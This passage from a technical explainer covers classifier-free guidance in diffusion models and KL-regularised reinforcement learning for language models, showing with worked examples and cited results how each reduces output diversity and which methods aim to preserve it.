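An earlier method, classifier guidance, trained a separate classifier on noisy images and pushed each sample towards higher classifier confidence. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, removed the need for a classifier. They trained one network to make predictions both with and without a label, by blanking out the label in a random 10 or 20% of examples. The sampler then uses

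guided score = ∇ log p(x) + w · [∇ log p(x | c) − ∇ log p(x)],

where c is the condition, such as a class or a prompt, and w is the guidance weight. At w = 0 the sampler ignores the condition, at w = 1 it samples in the ordinary conditional way, and above 1 it extrapolates. (Ho and Salimans use a weight that is smaller by one.) Every step takes two evaluations of the network instead of one.

The guided score is the gradient of the logarithm of

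p(x | c)^w · p(x)^(1−w),

which by Bayes' rule is proportional to p(x) · P(c | x)^w. On paper, then, guidance raises the probability that x deserves its label to the power w, so unmistakable examples gain on doubtful ones.

Strengthening the condition could also reduce the effect of labelling errors. In the earlier example, a labeller marked 20% of the bad texts and 95% of the good ones as "good", and asking for "good" left 2.3% bad text. At w = 2 the formula squares both rates, and the share of bad text falls to 0.5%. But this assumes that the labeller errs at random. If it always accepts one particular insult, P(good | x) is 1 for that insult and stays 1 when raised to any power. If the labels are perfect, the formula gives the filtered distribution at any positive w.

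### One number instead of an image

Suppose that each image is a single number. Without the condition, the numbers follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 4. With the condition, the mean is 2 and the variance 1. At w = 2, the formula gives another normal distribution with

1 / variance = 2 · (1/1) − 1 · (1/4) = 1.75, so the variance is 0.57, and

mean = (2 · 2/1 − 1 · 0/4) / 1.75 = 2.29.

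The samples land beyond the condition's mean of 2 and closer together. They move away from 0 because numbers near 0 are common even without the condition, which makes them weaker evidence for it.

### Why real samplers miss this distribution

The formula describes clean images, but the sampler combines scores for noisy ones. Adding noise blurs a distribution, and blurring it before raising it to a power gives a different result from blurring it afterwards. Following the guided scores through successive noise levels therefore doesn't produce the distribution in the formula.

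Bradley and Nakkiran proved this with two normal distributions that both have mean 0, one with variance 2 (unconditional) and one with variance 1 (conditional). At w = 2, the formula gives a variance of 0.67, the stochastic sampler 0.58 and the deterministic sampler 0.50. The same calculation for the example above, with perfect scores and very small steps, gives:

| Distribution | Mean | Variance |
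|---|---|---|
| Conditional, no guidance | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Formula, w = 2 | 2.29 | 0.57 |
| Stochastic sampler, w = 2 | 2.50 | 0.44 |
| Deterministic sampler, w = 2 | 2.76 | 0.25 |

Both samplers overshoot further and narrow the output more than the formula does. The formula would need w = 5 to reach a variance of 0.25.

Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues (2024), in *What does guidance do?*, studied two classes that never overlap, so each image's label is certain and the formula gives the same distribution at any weight w. Yet they proved that as w grows, the deterministic sampler's outputs concentrate near the edge of the class farthest from the other class. Guidance can therefore favor extreme examples even when all images in the class fit the label equally well.

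Their analysis also explains why very strong guidance distorts images. A guided sample first moves beyond the data and then returns. The network had little training data in that region, so its scores there may be wrong and the sample may never come back. For any average error in the scores, however small, they construct a case in which a large enough guidance weight leaves the sample outside the data.

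Moufad, Ghorbel and colleagues (2025), in *Conditional Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Gibbs-like Guidance*, worked out what the guided score lacks. To sample from the formula's distribution, the software would have to add

(w − 1) · ∇R,

where R is the Rényi divergence, a relative of the KL divergence. It measures how much the condition changes the model's beliefs about which clean image lies behind the current noisy one. The missing term acts as a repulsive force that keeps samples from collapsing onto one kind of image. It matters at high and medium noise and fades in proportion to σ² as the noise disappears.

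*Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design* (Jiang and Ma, 2026) derives the exact output distribution of the deterministic sampler. It is the formula multiplied by exp(−½ w(w − 1) D(x)) and normalised, where D(x) adds up the squared differences between the conditional and unconditional scores along the path that leads to x. Images whose paths cross regions where the two scores differ greatly are therefore rarer than the formula implies.

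### How variety disappears in three stages

A prompt usually allows several kinds of image. Jin, Shi and Gu (2025), in *Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models*, modelled this with a mixture of normal distributions, one for each kind, and found three stages:

1. While heavy noise hides all detail, the conditional score points towards the average of the different kinds. Guidance speeds up this movement and aims it at w times the average, which lies beyond it.
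2. As the noise falls, each sample settles on one kind of image. Guidance doesn't shrink the region that leads to a rare kind, but after the first stage few samples are still inside it.
3. When little noise remains, guidance pulls samples towards the centre of their kind and removes differences in detail.

They tested this account on real image models. For the prompt "A view of a bathroom that is clean", strong guidance in the early steps produced mostly bathrooms with large windows and cool colors, while weak early guidance gave more varied layouts. To test the last stage, they started several images from identical noise and disturbed them slightly halfway through. The final images differed by a mean squared error of 0.0103 when the guidance weight was low throughout, and 0.0025 when it was high in the late steps.

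Guidance reduces variety even when the network makes no errors. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Insights for Diffusion Guidance*, proved for mixtures of normal distributions with exact scores that guidance lowers the entropy of the deterministic sampler's output. Under mild conditions, it also raises the probability that a sample belongs to the requested class. They found that this probability doesn't rise smoothly when three classes lie in a line, because the effect of guidance changes abruptly once guidance becomes strong.

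### Fidelity against diversity

Ho and Salimans measured the effect on ImageNet photographs at 128 by 128 pixels, generating 50,000 images for each weight. The inception score is higher when a classifier recognises the images confidently. The Fréchet inception distance rises when images look wrong or lack variety, so lower is better.

| Guidance weight w | Fréchet distance | Inception score |
|---|---|---|
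| 1 (none) | 7.27 | 82 |
| 1.3 | 2.43 | 158 |
| 2 | 7.86 | 298 |
| 3 | 15.93 | 377 |
| 5 | 21.53 | 421 |

The inception score keeps rising as the guidance weight w increases, but the distance is lowest at w = 1.3, and from w = 2 upward it is worse than without guidance. Strongly guided images also had oversaturated colors. If the model's conditional distribution were exact, guidance could only do harm. The improvement at w = 1.3 therefore suggests that the unguided model spreads its probability too widely, as likelihood-trained models tend to do when they can't match their data, and that mild guidance corrects this.

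Metzer, Elad and colleagues (2026), in *Perception–Alignment Tradeoff in CFG Based Sampling*, compare the average rise in log P(c | x) with the KL divergence from the guided samples to the model's own conditional distribution. They prove that no way of sampling or fine-tuning achieves a larger rise at a given divergence than the distribution in the formula. Even with that distribution, a small further rise increases the divergence by w − 1 times as much, so each improvement adds more divergence than the last.

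In the example with single numbers, the deterministic sampler at w = 2 gains 0.44 nats with a divergence of 0.61. The formula's distribution at w = 5 has the same gain, to two decimals, with a divergence of only 0.44. Metzer and colleagues found such a gap in DiT-XL/2, an older ImageNet model, at every weight they tested. However, they measure divergence from the model's own distribution, not from real images, and moving away from a flawed distribution can be an improvement, as Ho and Salimans' results at w = 1.3 show.

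Adding the gain and the cost gives the loss of coverage, which measures how much less of the model's unconditional range the samples cover. In the example, the formula at w = 2 keeps 68% of the coverage that the condition has without guidance, and the deterministic sampler keeps 35%. In tests on 100 ImageNet classes, the estimated loss under the ideal distribution correlated at 0.75 to 0.79 with an independent measure of lost diversity. For the real sampler, the correlation was 0.46 to 0.53.

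How much variety is lost also depends on the prompt, so using the same weight for every prompt is crude. With FLUX.2 Klein 4B, a recent text-to-image model, pictures of houses still showed different buildings and framing at w = 13. But by w = 6.25, a recommended setting, pictures of corgis in space all showed the same pose on a bicycle in front of a galaxy.

### Guiding only in some steps

The three-stage account suggests using weak guidance at the start and end of sampling and strong guidance in the middle. Jin, Shi and Gu tried this with ten sampling steps. They measured quality with ImageReward, a model trained on human preferences, and also scored the images' diversity.

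| Guidance | Weight | Quality | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 3 | 0.89 | 1.07 |
| Constant | 9 | 0.22 | 1.08 |
| Weak, strong, weak | 7 | 0.95 | 1.20 |
| Weak, strong, weak | 9 | 0.93 | 1.22 |

The large gap at a weight of 9 is misleading because that weight is far too high for constant guidance with so few steps. When each method uses its best weight (3 or 7), the schedule still does better on both measures, though by much less on quality. With 20 steps at a weight of 9, the diversity scores were almost equal (1.20 and 1.23). The diversity measure is also doubtful, because it didn't fall when constant guidance became stronger. It may count distorted images as varied.

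Jiang and Ma derived a related schedule from their exact formula. The rate at which standard diffusion models add noise varies about a hundredfold, so constant guidance has most of its effect at high noise, where rare kinds are lost according to the three-stage account. Their schedule evens out that effect across noise levels, and it reduced oversaturation in three versions of Stable Diffusion.

### Gibbs-like guidance

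Moufad and colleagues limit the error from the missing repulsive term by using guidance only where that term is small. Their method first generates a complete image with little or no guidance, which preserves variety. It then adds a moderate amount of noise and removes it with guidance, and usually does this twice. The method is named after Gibbs sampling, a statistical method that also improves a sample by repeatedly redrawing parts of it.

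They compared this with constant guidance and with guidance limited to medium noise levels, on ImageNet at 512 by 512 pixels. All methods used 32 sampling steps. The table shows the results for the largest model, EDM2-XXL. Precision measures how plausible the images are, and recall measures how varied they are.

| Guidance | Fréchet distance | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1.81 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
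| Medium noise only | 1.50 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Gibbs-like | 1.48 | 0.70 | 0.68 |

Both remedies improved plausibility and variety together, which shows that constant guidance loses some of each unnecessarily. But Gibbs-like guidance was hardly better than limited guidance, which simply switches guidance off at high and low noise. On a smaller model, Gibbs-like guidance had a slightly worse Fréchet distance, at 1.78 against 1.71. Its advantage was clearer in generating sound from text, where a mildly guided first pass and one round of refinement lowered a similar distance for audio from 1.78 to 1.61, while limited guidance reached 1.74.

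### Choosing the starting noise

Some starting points lead to the same image again and again. Li, Liu and Kawaguchi (2026), in *Initialization is Half the Battle*, identify them by the distance between the model's conditional and unconditional predictions of the final image at the first step. A large distance means a strong pull, usually towards the dominant kind of image. Their method, DivIn, changes the starting noise to reduce this distance, adds fresh randomness, and keeps the result close to ordinary noise so that the model can still handle it.

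They generated 10,000 images of ImageNet classes with Stable Diffusion 1.4:

| Method | Recall | Precision | Fréchet distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary guidance | 0.503 | 0.833 | 16.7 |
| Chosen starting noise | 0.569 | 0.825 | 16.2 |
| Guidance in some steps | 0.564 | 0.826 | 15.5 |
| Both | 0.576 | 0.825 | 15.9 |

Choosing the noise took 3% more time and gave about as much variety as applying guidance in only some steps. Combining the two added little, and the differences in recall among the last three rows are within the variation between runs. DivIn can still help where other methods fail. For the prompt "Van Gogh painting", ordinary guidance and three other diversity methods kept producing near-copies of one famous picture, and adding DivIn to any of them produced different paintings. A related method in *Beyond Pairwise Repulsion* (2026) chooses the starting noises for a whole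 batch together so that the images differ from one another.

### Guidance in language models

For models that generate tokens, guidance works on the logits, the scores that the softmax turns into probabilities. *Progress by Pieces* (2025) gives the resulting distribution for each token, which in the present notation is

Q_w(token) ∝ Q(token | c) · [Q(token | c) / Q(token)]^(w−1).

Here c is the prompt, and both probabilities also depend on the tokens so far. The software rescales the probabilities at each token, so the probabilities of whole texts don't follow the formula p(x | c)^w p(x)^(1−w). Similarly, sampling at a low temperature differs from raising the probabilities of whole sequences to a power.

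Guidance also differs from a lower temperature in which tokens it favors. A low temperature favors tokens that are likely, while guidance favors tokens that the prompt makes more likely than before. In this invented example, the model has four possible next tokens:

| Next token | Without the prompt | With the prompt | Guided, w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a stock reply | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.354 |
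| Start of relevant reply A | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.292 |
| Start of relevant reply B | 0.05 | 0.149 | 0.289 |
| Odd token | 0.00001 | 0.001 | 0.065 |

The stock reply loses half its probability, and the relevant replies gain. Even without the odd token, entropy rises from 0.82 to 1.09 nats, so guidance increases useful variety in this case. This may reconcile two descriptions of guidance in diffusion language models, which generate text by filling in masked tokens. *Discrete Diffusion in Large Language and Multimodal Models* (2025), a survey, says guidance promotes diversity by reducing generic replies that ignore the prompt. *Improving Text Style Transfer using Masked Diffusion Language Models with Inference-time Scaling* (2025) describes the guidance weight as a trade-off between diversity and fidelity. If the prompt already concentrates probability on a few specific replies, guidance usually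 narrows the output further.

Guidance risks promoting tokens that are very unlikely even with the prompt. The prompt makes the odd token 100 times as likely, so guidance raises its probability from 0.1% to 6.5%, whereas lowering the temperature would have made it rarer. Small errors in the token's probabilities with and without the prompt matter a great deal, because guidance depends on their ratio. Discarding tokens that are unlikely under the prompt before applying guidance would remove this risk.

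Guidance is used mostly in token-based models for images and music. *Demystifying Classifier-Free Guidance for Auto-Regressive Image Generation* (2026) helps explain why such image models need it. The tokens with the highest logits are largely the same with and without the prompt, and the prompt changes the logits by much less than their overall size. Guidance amplifies this small change. *Guidance Contrastive Token Credit Assignment for Discrete Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that guidance isn't widely used in ordinary language models. Guidance needs a second prediction for every token, and training on instructions already teaches these models to follow prompts.

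### Building the effect into training

A network can also learn the guided prediction, so that sampling needs one evaluation per step instead of two. The most direct way is distillation, which trains a student network to match the guided combination of the two predictions. In Ho and Salimans' table, the best Fréchet distance was 3.02 with 128 guided steps and 2.43 with 256. A student that copied the guided predictions perfectly could take 256 steps with the same number of network evaluations as 128 guided steps.

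Training can reach the same result without a guided teacher by applying the ordinary loss to a diluted prediction:

(1/w) · new network + (1 − 1/w) · unconditional prediction.

The loss is lowest when this mixture equals the correct conditional prediction. At w = 2, the new network must therefore output twice the conditional prediction minus the unconditional one, which is the guided prediction. GEM uses a similar trick in the opposite direction, to make a language model's output distribution flatter.

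Both methods train the network to match the guided score, so the samplers' errors remain. In the example with single numbers, a perfectly trained network with w = 2 and a deterministic sampler would still produce a mean of 2.76 and a variance of 0.25. Developers also can't change the weight after training unless the network takes it as an input.

*Guidance Contrastive Token Credit Assignment for Discrete Policy Optimization* applies the contrast to reinforcement learning for language and image models. It compares the model's predictions for a prompt and for a negative prompt, such as an empty one or "bad quality, deformed", and uses the difference to decide how much credit each token in an answer receives. Two common ways of scaling these differences were sensitive to outliers, like the odd token in the example that gained too much from a large ratio. The paper instead spaces the weights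 evenly by rank.

Reinforcement learning can also aim at the formula itself, as Metzer and colleagues point out. If the reward for an output is log [p(x | c) / p(x)], the tilted distribution with temperature 1/(w − 1) is

p(x | c) · exp((w − 1) · log [p(x | c) / p(x)]) = p(x | c)^w · p(x)^(1−w),

before normalisation. Perfect training towards this target would give the mean of 2.29 and variance of 0.57 that guided samplers miss. It requires a reward for complete outputs, whereas guidance needs only the two predictions at each step.

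## What if the target is the model's own output with the wrong answers removed?

When a verifier can check complete outputs, the natural target is the base model's distribution with the wrong answers removed, as in the five-answer example. Reinforcement learning with a verifier has nearly the same target if it penalizes moving away from the base model. But the trained models' outputs are often much less varied than the target.

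### Filtered and tilted distributions

Let Q₀ be the base model, r(y) the reward for output y, and A the probability that the base model answers correctly. With a verifier, r(y) is 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one, and the filtered distribution is

P*(y) = Q₀(y) · r(y) / A.

The tilted distribution keeps the wrong answers but makes them less likely:

P_β(y) = Q₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ Q₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β).

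Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty maximises the average reward minus β · KL(Q, Q₀), where Q is the model in training and β sets the strength of the penalty. To find the target of this training, write out the reverse KL divergence between the model and the tilted distribution:

KL(Q, P_β) = Σ Q(y) log [Q(y) · Z / (Q₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β))]

= KL(Q, Q₀) − (average reward) / β + log Z.

Multiplying by −β and rearranging gives

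average reward − β · KL(Q, Q₀) = β log Z − β · KL(Q, P_β).

Z doesn't depend on Q, so maximising the left side minimises KL(Q, P_β). The target is therefore the tilted distribution for any reward, not only a verifier's. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) treat the base model as the prior and the reward as evidence. They also warn that maximising the reward without a penalty makes the distribution collapse.

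In the five-answer example, where half of the base model's answers are valid, the targets are:

| Penalty β | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ | y₄ (invalid) | y₅ (invalid) | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.146 | 0.322 | 0.263 | 0.134 | 0.134 | 73% |
| 0.25 | 0.196 | 0.432 | 0.354 | 0.009 | 0.009 | 98% |
| Approaching 0 | 0.200 | 0.440 | 0.360 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

The valid answers keep their proportions throughout, and the limit is the filtered distribution.

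The penalty multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(1/β), so its effect on a prompt depends on how often the base model already answers it correctly. At β = 0.25, a success rate of 50% rises to 98%, but one of 1% rises only to 36%. Dymetman suggests choosing the desired success rate first and calculating β from it. To reach 90%, β should be 0.23 if the base model succeeds 10% of the time and 0.45 if it succeeds half the time.

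### Why a small penalty can lead to collapse

Without a penalty, the reward can't distinguish one valid answer from many. The filtered distribution and a model that always answers y₁ both have an average reward of 1. The penalty breaks this tie. For any model that gives only valid answers,

KL(Q, Q₀) = KL(Q, P*) + log(1/A),

so the filtered distribution is the fully valid one closest to the base model. In the example, its divergence from the base model is 0.69 nats, compared with 2.30 for the model that always answers y₁.

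However, training multiplies this difference by β. At β = 0.01, the penalty for abandoning y₂ and y₃ is only 0.016, the same as for losing 1.6 percentage points of reliability. This would not matter if the model could match the filtered distribution exactly, but Dymetman argues that real networks usually can't, and that a small penalty then favors a narrow model with few errors over a varied one with slightly more.

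Four candidates for the five-answer example illustrate the argument. The last four columns give each candidate's reverse KL divergence from the tilted distribution, which training is meant to minimise.

| Candidate | Valid | β = 1 | β = 0.25 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered distribution | 100% | 0.31 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Filtered distribution with 7% invalid answers mixed in | 93% | 0.13 | 0.05 | 1.15 | 6.75 |
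| y₃ 88% of the time | 98% | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.93 | 2.53 |
| Always y₁ | 100% | 1.92 | 1.63 | 1.61 | 1.61 |

Suppose the network can't represent the first candidate. Weakening the penalty then moves the best available model further from the filtered distribution, even though the target itself gets closer. At β = 1 and β = 0.25, the second candidate is best, and its total variation distance from the filtered distribution is only 0.07. At β = 0.05, the best is the model that mostly answers y₃, at a distance of 0.54. At β = 0.01, it is the model that always answers y₁, at a distance of 0.80.

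The narrow candidates are also easy for a network to learn. Repeating one answer only requires making one token likely at each step, while keeping all valid answers in proportion requires adjusting the probabilities wherever two answers diverge, to account for how many valid continuations follow. For some combinations of base model and verifier, no model that writes token by token can keep those proportions.

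Dymetman tested the argument on sequences of three digits, each 0, 1 or 2, which were valid if the first digit equalled the last. The trained model generated each digit from only the one before it, so it had no access to the first digit when generating the last. At β = 0.2, 97% of its outputs were 000, 111 or 222, and at β = 0.1, 97% were 000. The filtered distribution gives about 49% of its probability to the six valid sequences other than 000, 111 and 222.

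A model of the same kind trained with forward KL still produced varied sequences, but only 39% of them were valid, compared with about 35% for the base model. Changing the divergence prevented the collapse but lost nearly all of the gain in reliability.

A model can also collapse even with enough capacity to represent the filtered distribution. One such model collapsed at a small β because the strong early push towards validity led it to a narrow solution. Starting from a model trained with a moderate penalty made the collapse much milder. Dymetman presents the general argument as a prediction, not a theorem, because it depends on what real networks learn easily.

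### Reversing the penalty

Since reverse KL is lenient about missing answers, using forward KL as the penalty might seem to solve the problem. But reversing the penalty changes the target too. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) gives the best distribution under a penalty of β · KL(Q₀, Q) as

β · Q₀(y) / (c − r(y)),

where the constant c makes the probabilities sum to one. All correct answers have the same reward, so this formula also multiplies them by the same factor. In the five-answer example, the target is 71% valid at β = 1 and 89% valid at β = 0.25, and y₂ is still 2.2 times as likely as y₁. A reverse-KL penalty of about 0.48 has the same target as the forward-KL penalty of 0.25. With a verifier and a perfect network, reversing the penalty therefore does no more than change its strength.

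*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* makes the broader point that a target can be narrow even without training error. GX-Chen and colleagues show that with a weak penalty and equal rewards for correct answers, the targets under both penalties tend to be concentrated. If the base model makes one correct solution a thousand times as likely as another, so does the target. Unequal rewards can narrow the target further. Under a reverse-KL penalty of 0.01, a reward advantage of 0.1 multiplies an answer's probability relative to its rival's by 22,000.

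One remedy, MARA, changes the reward so that the target has several modes. In principle, adding β · log(1/Q₀(y)) to the reward of each correct answer would make all correct answers equally likely, because it cancels their base probabilities. But equal probabilities aren't always desirable, since a problem may have a few clear solutions and billions of correct but rambling ones, and sampling them evenly would almost always produce a rambling one. The filtered distribution keeps the base model's tendency to produce clear solutions, along with its biases.

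### Rewarding correct answers that have become rare

A model Q could also be trained directly towards the filtered distribution P*. Reverse KL, KL(Q, P*), doesn't work here because it is infinite if Q gives any probability to a wrong answer, as every softmax model does. *MaD-RL* (2026), which trains models to match known distributions, had to replace the zeros in its target with small positive numbers for its reverse-KL experiments. Forward KL, KL(P*, Q), avoids this problem because it averages only over correct answers.

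Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020) introduced this approach for language models in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, with conditions such as the presence of a particular word. Their method, a distributional policy gradient, samples from the current model and follows

−∇ KL(P*, Q) = Σ Q(y) · [P*(y)/Q(y)] · ∇ log Q(y).

This looks like ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward P*(y)/Q(y). The reward is zero for a wrong answer, and is larger for a correct answer the further its probability has fallen below the target. If the samples come from the base model instead, the method reduces to supervised fine-tuning on the base model's correct answers. Sampling from the current model wastes fewer samples on wrong answers and provides new examples at every step.

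Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, extended the method to the α-divergences, a family that runs from forward KL (α = 0) to reverse KL (α = 1). Apart from constants, the reward becomes

(P*(y)/Q(y))^(1−α).

Suppose training has reached the candidate that answers y₃ 88% of the time. The rewards would be:

| Answer | Target | Model | α = 0 | α = 0.25 | α = 0.999 |
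|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 0.20 | 0.05 | 4.00 | 2.83 | 1.00 |
| y₂ | 0.44 | 0.05 | 8.80 | 5.11 | 1.00 |
| y₃ | 0.36 | 0.88 | 0.41 | 0.51 | 1.00 |
| y₄ or y₅ | 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At low α, training shifts probability from y₃ to the two valid answers that the model rarely produces. Near α = 1, every valid answer receives a reward of almost exactly 1, so the method becomes ordinary reinforcement learning without a penalty.

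### The test on formal proofs

Kruszewski and colleagues tested this on theorem proving in Lean, a language in which software can check every step of a proof. They started from DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, a model with 7 billion parameters. Of 10,000 problems known to be solvable, they kept 200 for testing. They trained the model with each method for 200 steps, using 512 attempted proofs per step.

The table gives the percentage of test problems solved with one attempt and with at least one of 256.

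| Training | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 55.3 | 86.5 |
| GRPO without a penalty | 70.0 | 81.0 |
| GRPO with a strong KL penalty | 60.7 | 87.0 |
| GRPO with a bonus for unlikely proofs | 67.7 | 86.0 |
| α = 0 (forward KL) | 61.8 | 88.0 |
| α = 0.25 | 62.0 | 88.5 |
| α = 0.9 | 67.0 | 86.0 |
| α = 0.995 | 72.0 | 82.5 |

GRPO without a penalty did far better than the base model when each had one attempt per problem, but the base model overtook it by 16 attempts. GRPO made many problems of medium difficulty easy, but made some hard ones unsolvable within 256 attempts. On one problem that Kruszewski and colleagues examined, it wrote the same proof 16 times. Increasing α gradually moved the model from wide coverage to high reliability.

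The test set has 200 problems, so each problem is worth half a point. GRPO's loss of coverage was 11 problems, while α = 0.25 solved only four more than the base model and three more than GRPO with a strong penalty. The bonus for unlikely proofs also did about as well as α = 0.9. The evidence that GRPO without a penalty narrows the model is therefore stronger than the evidence that α-divergences are the best remedy.

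Another measure of variety, the entropy of the earlier theorems that the proofs cited, fell from 4.14 nats for the base model to 2.60 with GRPO, but only to 3.87 at α = 0.25. This measure includes failed proofs, so some of the drop may reflect the loss of useless attempts.

None of the models came close to the filtered distribution, which would solve every solvable problem on the first attempt. The experiment doesn't show whether the divergence matters because it changes the best model the network can represent or because it changes the path of training. Kruszewski and colleagues propose raising α gradually to find out. They also acknowledge that nearly all of their evidence comes from one model and one task, and that training at low α is unstable unless they cap the rewards. All the models sampled at temperature 1, so it is unclear how much of the gain in pass@1 a lower temperature could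 have provided.

### Maximising the likelihood of success

Another way to keep coverage is to change how much the model learns from each problem. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Tajwar et al., 2026) applies likelihood training to the event that the model succeeds. If p is the probability that the model solves a given problem, standard reinforcement learning maximises the average of p, while the paper's method, MaxRL, aims to maximise the average of log p.

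The logarithm can be written as an infinite sum:

log p = −[(1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …].

Since (1 − p)^k is the probability that k attempts all fail, it equals 1 − pass@k. Taking gradients gives

∇ log p = ∇ pass@1 + ½ ∇ pass@2 + ⅓ ∇ pass@3 + …

Standard reinforcement learning keeps only the first term. The later terms reward rare successes, because they improve when the model goes from almost never solving a problem to solving it within several attempts.

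As in cross-entropy training on single tokens, the logarithm adds a weight of 1/p, where p is the problem's pass rate. The weight is 100 for a pass rate of 0.01 and 2 for a pass rate of 0.5.

In practice, the program makes N attempts at a problem, of which K succeed. The standard method adds up the gradients of the successful attempts and divides by N, while MaxRL divides by K. If one attempt in 16 succeeds, the standard method takes a sixteenth of a step in that attempt's direction and MaxRL takes a full step. If none succeeds, neither method updates the model. Tajwar and colleagues prove that dividing by K gives, on average, the gradient of the first N terms of the sum. More attempts therefore bring MaxRL's objective closer to log p, while in the standard method they only reduce noise in the gradient.

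With a finite number of attempts, very hard problems get less than their full weight:

| Method | Weight at p = 0.01 | Weight at p = 0.5 | Weight at p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO | 10.1 | 2.0 | 10.1 |
| MaxRL, 16 terms | 14.9 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Full log-likelihood | 100 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

GRPO also gives more weight to hard problems, because it divides rewards by their standard deviation. But this division gives nearly solved problems the same high weight, which Tajwar and colleagues suspect contributes to GRPO's loss of coverage.

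### Results of MaxRL

Image classification allowed a direct comparison with likelihood training, because the probability of the right class can be computed exactly. With enough attempts per image, MaxRL closely matched cross-entropy training on ImageNet. Standard reinforcement learning made little progress because it started with almost no correct guesses.

In a second experiment, a network with 3 million parameters learned to solve a million different mazes. MaxRL with 4 training attempts per maze beat RLOO, a standard reinforcement learning method, with 128. With 16 attempts, it also beat GRPO with 128. Both results held for every number of attempts allowed at test time.

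One experiment trained a 360-million-parameter model for up to 50 passes over a fixed set of school mathematics problems. GRPO and RLOO reached their best accuracy after about 10 passes and then lost a lot of coverage. MaxRL improved more slowly, but it overtook them after about 30 passes and reached a higher peak. Its pass@k was above the base model's for much of the training.

In the largest experiment, Qwen3 base models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters trained on about 50,000 mathematics problems, with 16 attempts per problem. On four tests, MaxRL matched or beat GRPO at pass@1. Its pass@k was higher than both GRPO's and the base model's in seven of the eight combinations of model and test. With a perfect verifier to pick out correct answers, GRPO needed 2.3 to 19.2 times as many samples as MaxRL to reach the same coverage.

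These results are more encouraging than those on formal proofs, because pass@1 didn't fall. However, the models are small, and the method as tested requires a yes-or-no reward and attempts sampled from the current model.

In *RL2ML*, Zheng (2026) questions whether log p is the best objective when attempts are limited. Zheng replaces the weight 1/p with 1/p^γ, which gives standard reinforcement learning at γ = 0 and maximum likelihood at γ = 1. At γ = 2 with 16 attempts, a problem with one success would move the model 8.5 times as strongly as a problem with 16 successes, but the direction of that update would depend on a single answer. Even at γ = 1 the extra noise may outweigh the benefit, so the best γ depends on the problems, the number of attempts and the measure of success. Zheng gives conditions under which a γ below 1 would be better, but doesn't test them in training runs.

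### A target that moves with the model

MaxRL protects coverage across problems but not variety among the answers to one problem. In the five-answer example, a model that always answers y₁ has p = 1 and log p = 0, the best possible score.

Huang and colleagues relate this to the filtered distribution. Filtering the current model instead of the base model divides every correct answer's probability by p. The forward KL divergence between this filtered version and the model is therefore log(1/p), so maximising log p moves the model towards its own filtered version. Because the target changes with the model, if y₂ disappears from the model, it also disappears from the target, and MaxRL has no fixed reference that could restore lost answers.

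If every step raised all correct answers by the same factor, their proportions would never change. Ordinary gradient steps don't do this, as Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) show in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*. They analyse a model with a separate logit for each answer, trained to maximise the average reward without sampling noise. The ratio of two answers' probabilities then changes at the rate

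d/dt log(p₁/p₂) = p₁a₁ − p₂a₂,

where a is an answer's reward minus the current average. Two correct answers have the same positive a, so the more common one pulls ahead.

Suppose two correct answers have probabilities of 40% and 20%, and a wrong one has 40%. When training has reduced the wrong answer to 1%, the correct answers are at 88% and 11%. Filtering would have left them at 67% and 33%. Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse is inevitable under this objective. When rewards are equal, however, collapse slows as the wrong answers disappear, because a approaches zero. Adding a KL penalty towards the base model changes the objective so that its optimum keeps a variety of answers.

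Sampling noise adds to this drift in real training, as it does when a model trains repeatedly on its own outputs. Huang and colleagues found that in reinforcement learning, the usual ways of reducing noise, such as subtracting the average reward, also slowed the loss of entropy.

### Dividing rewards by frequency

Sinha and colleagues propose inverse probability scaling, which divides an answer's reward by how often that answer occurs among the current samples. An answer's probability then no longer rises faster just because the answer is common. The resulting target gives each answer a probability proportional to its reward, so with a verifier, all correct answers are equally likely. In the five-answer example, y₁, y₂ and y₃ would each have a probability of one third, whatever their probabilities under the base model.

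The method was tested on HypoSpace, a set of puzzles that each have many valid answers, all of which a program can list. The table shows the percentage of valid answers that each model found, averaged over five training runs.

| Task | GRPO | GRPO with inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Causal diagrams that fit experimental data | 16.0 | 43.9 |
| Three-dimensional structures that fit a view from above | 31.6 | 90.0 |
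| Logical rules that fit observed traits | 9.5 | 60.7 |

In a drug-discovery task with 10,000 evaluations, the method found 1,580 different molecules that scored above 0.85, compared with 418 for REINVENT, an established method.

These are the largest gains in variety among the methods discussed here, but the tasks suit the method well. The program has to recognise when two samples give the same answer. If it compared complete texts, nearly every long solution would be unique, so the frequencies would be equal and the scaling would have no effect. But a program that compares only final answers can't preserve different routes to the same answer. In a small grid experiment, the method kept the model reaching two goals equally often, but the model still used only a few of the paths to each.

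The results also depend on the settings. The method estimates frequency from a small group of samples and puts a lower limit on the estimate to prevent extreme rewards. With a limit of 0.2, the score on causal diagrams was 17.6% with groups of 4, 43.9% with 16, 25.6% with 32 and 42.2% with 64. This uneven pattern suggests a developer would have to tune the method for each task.

### Penalising only the loss of variety

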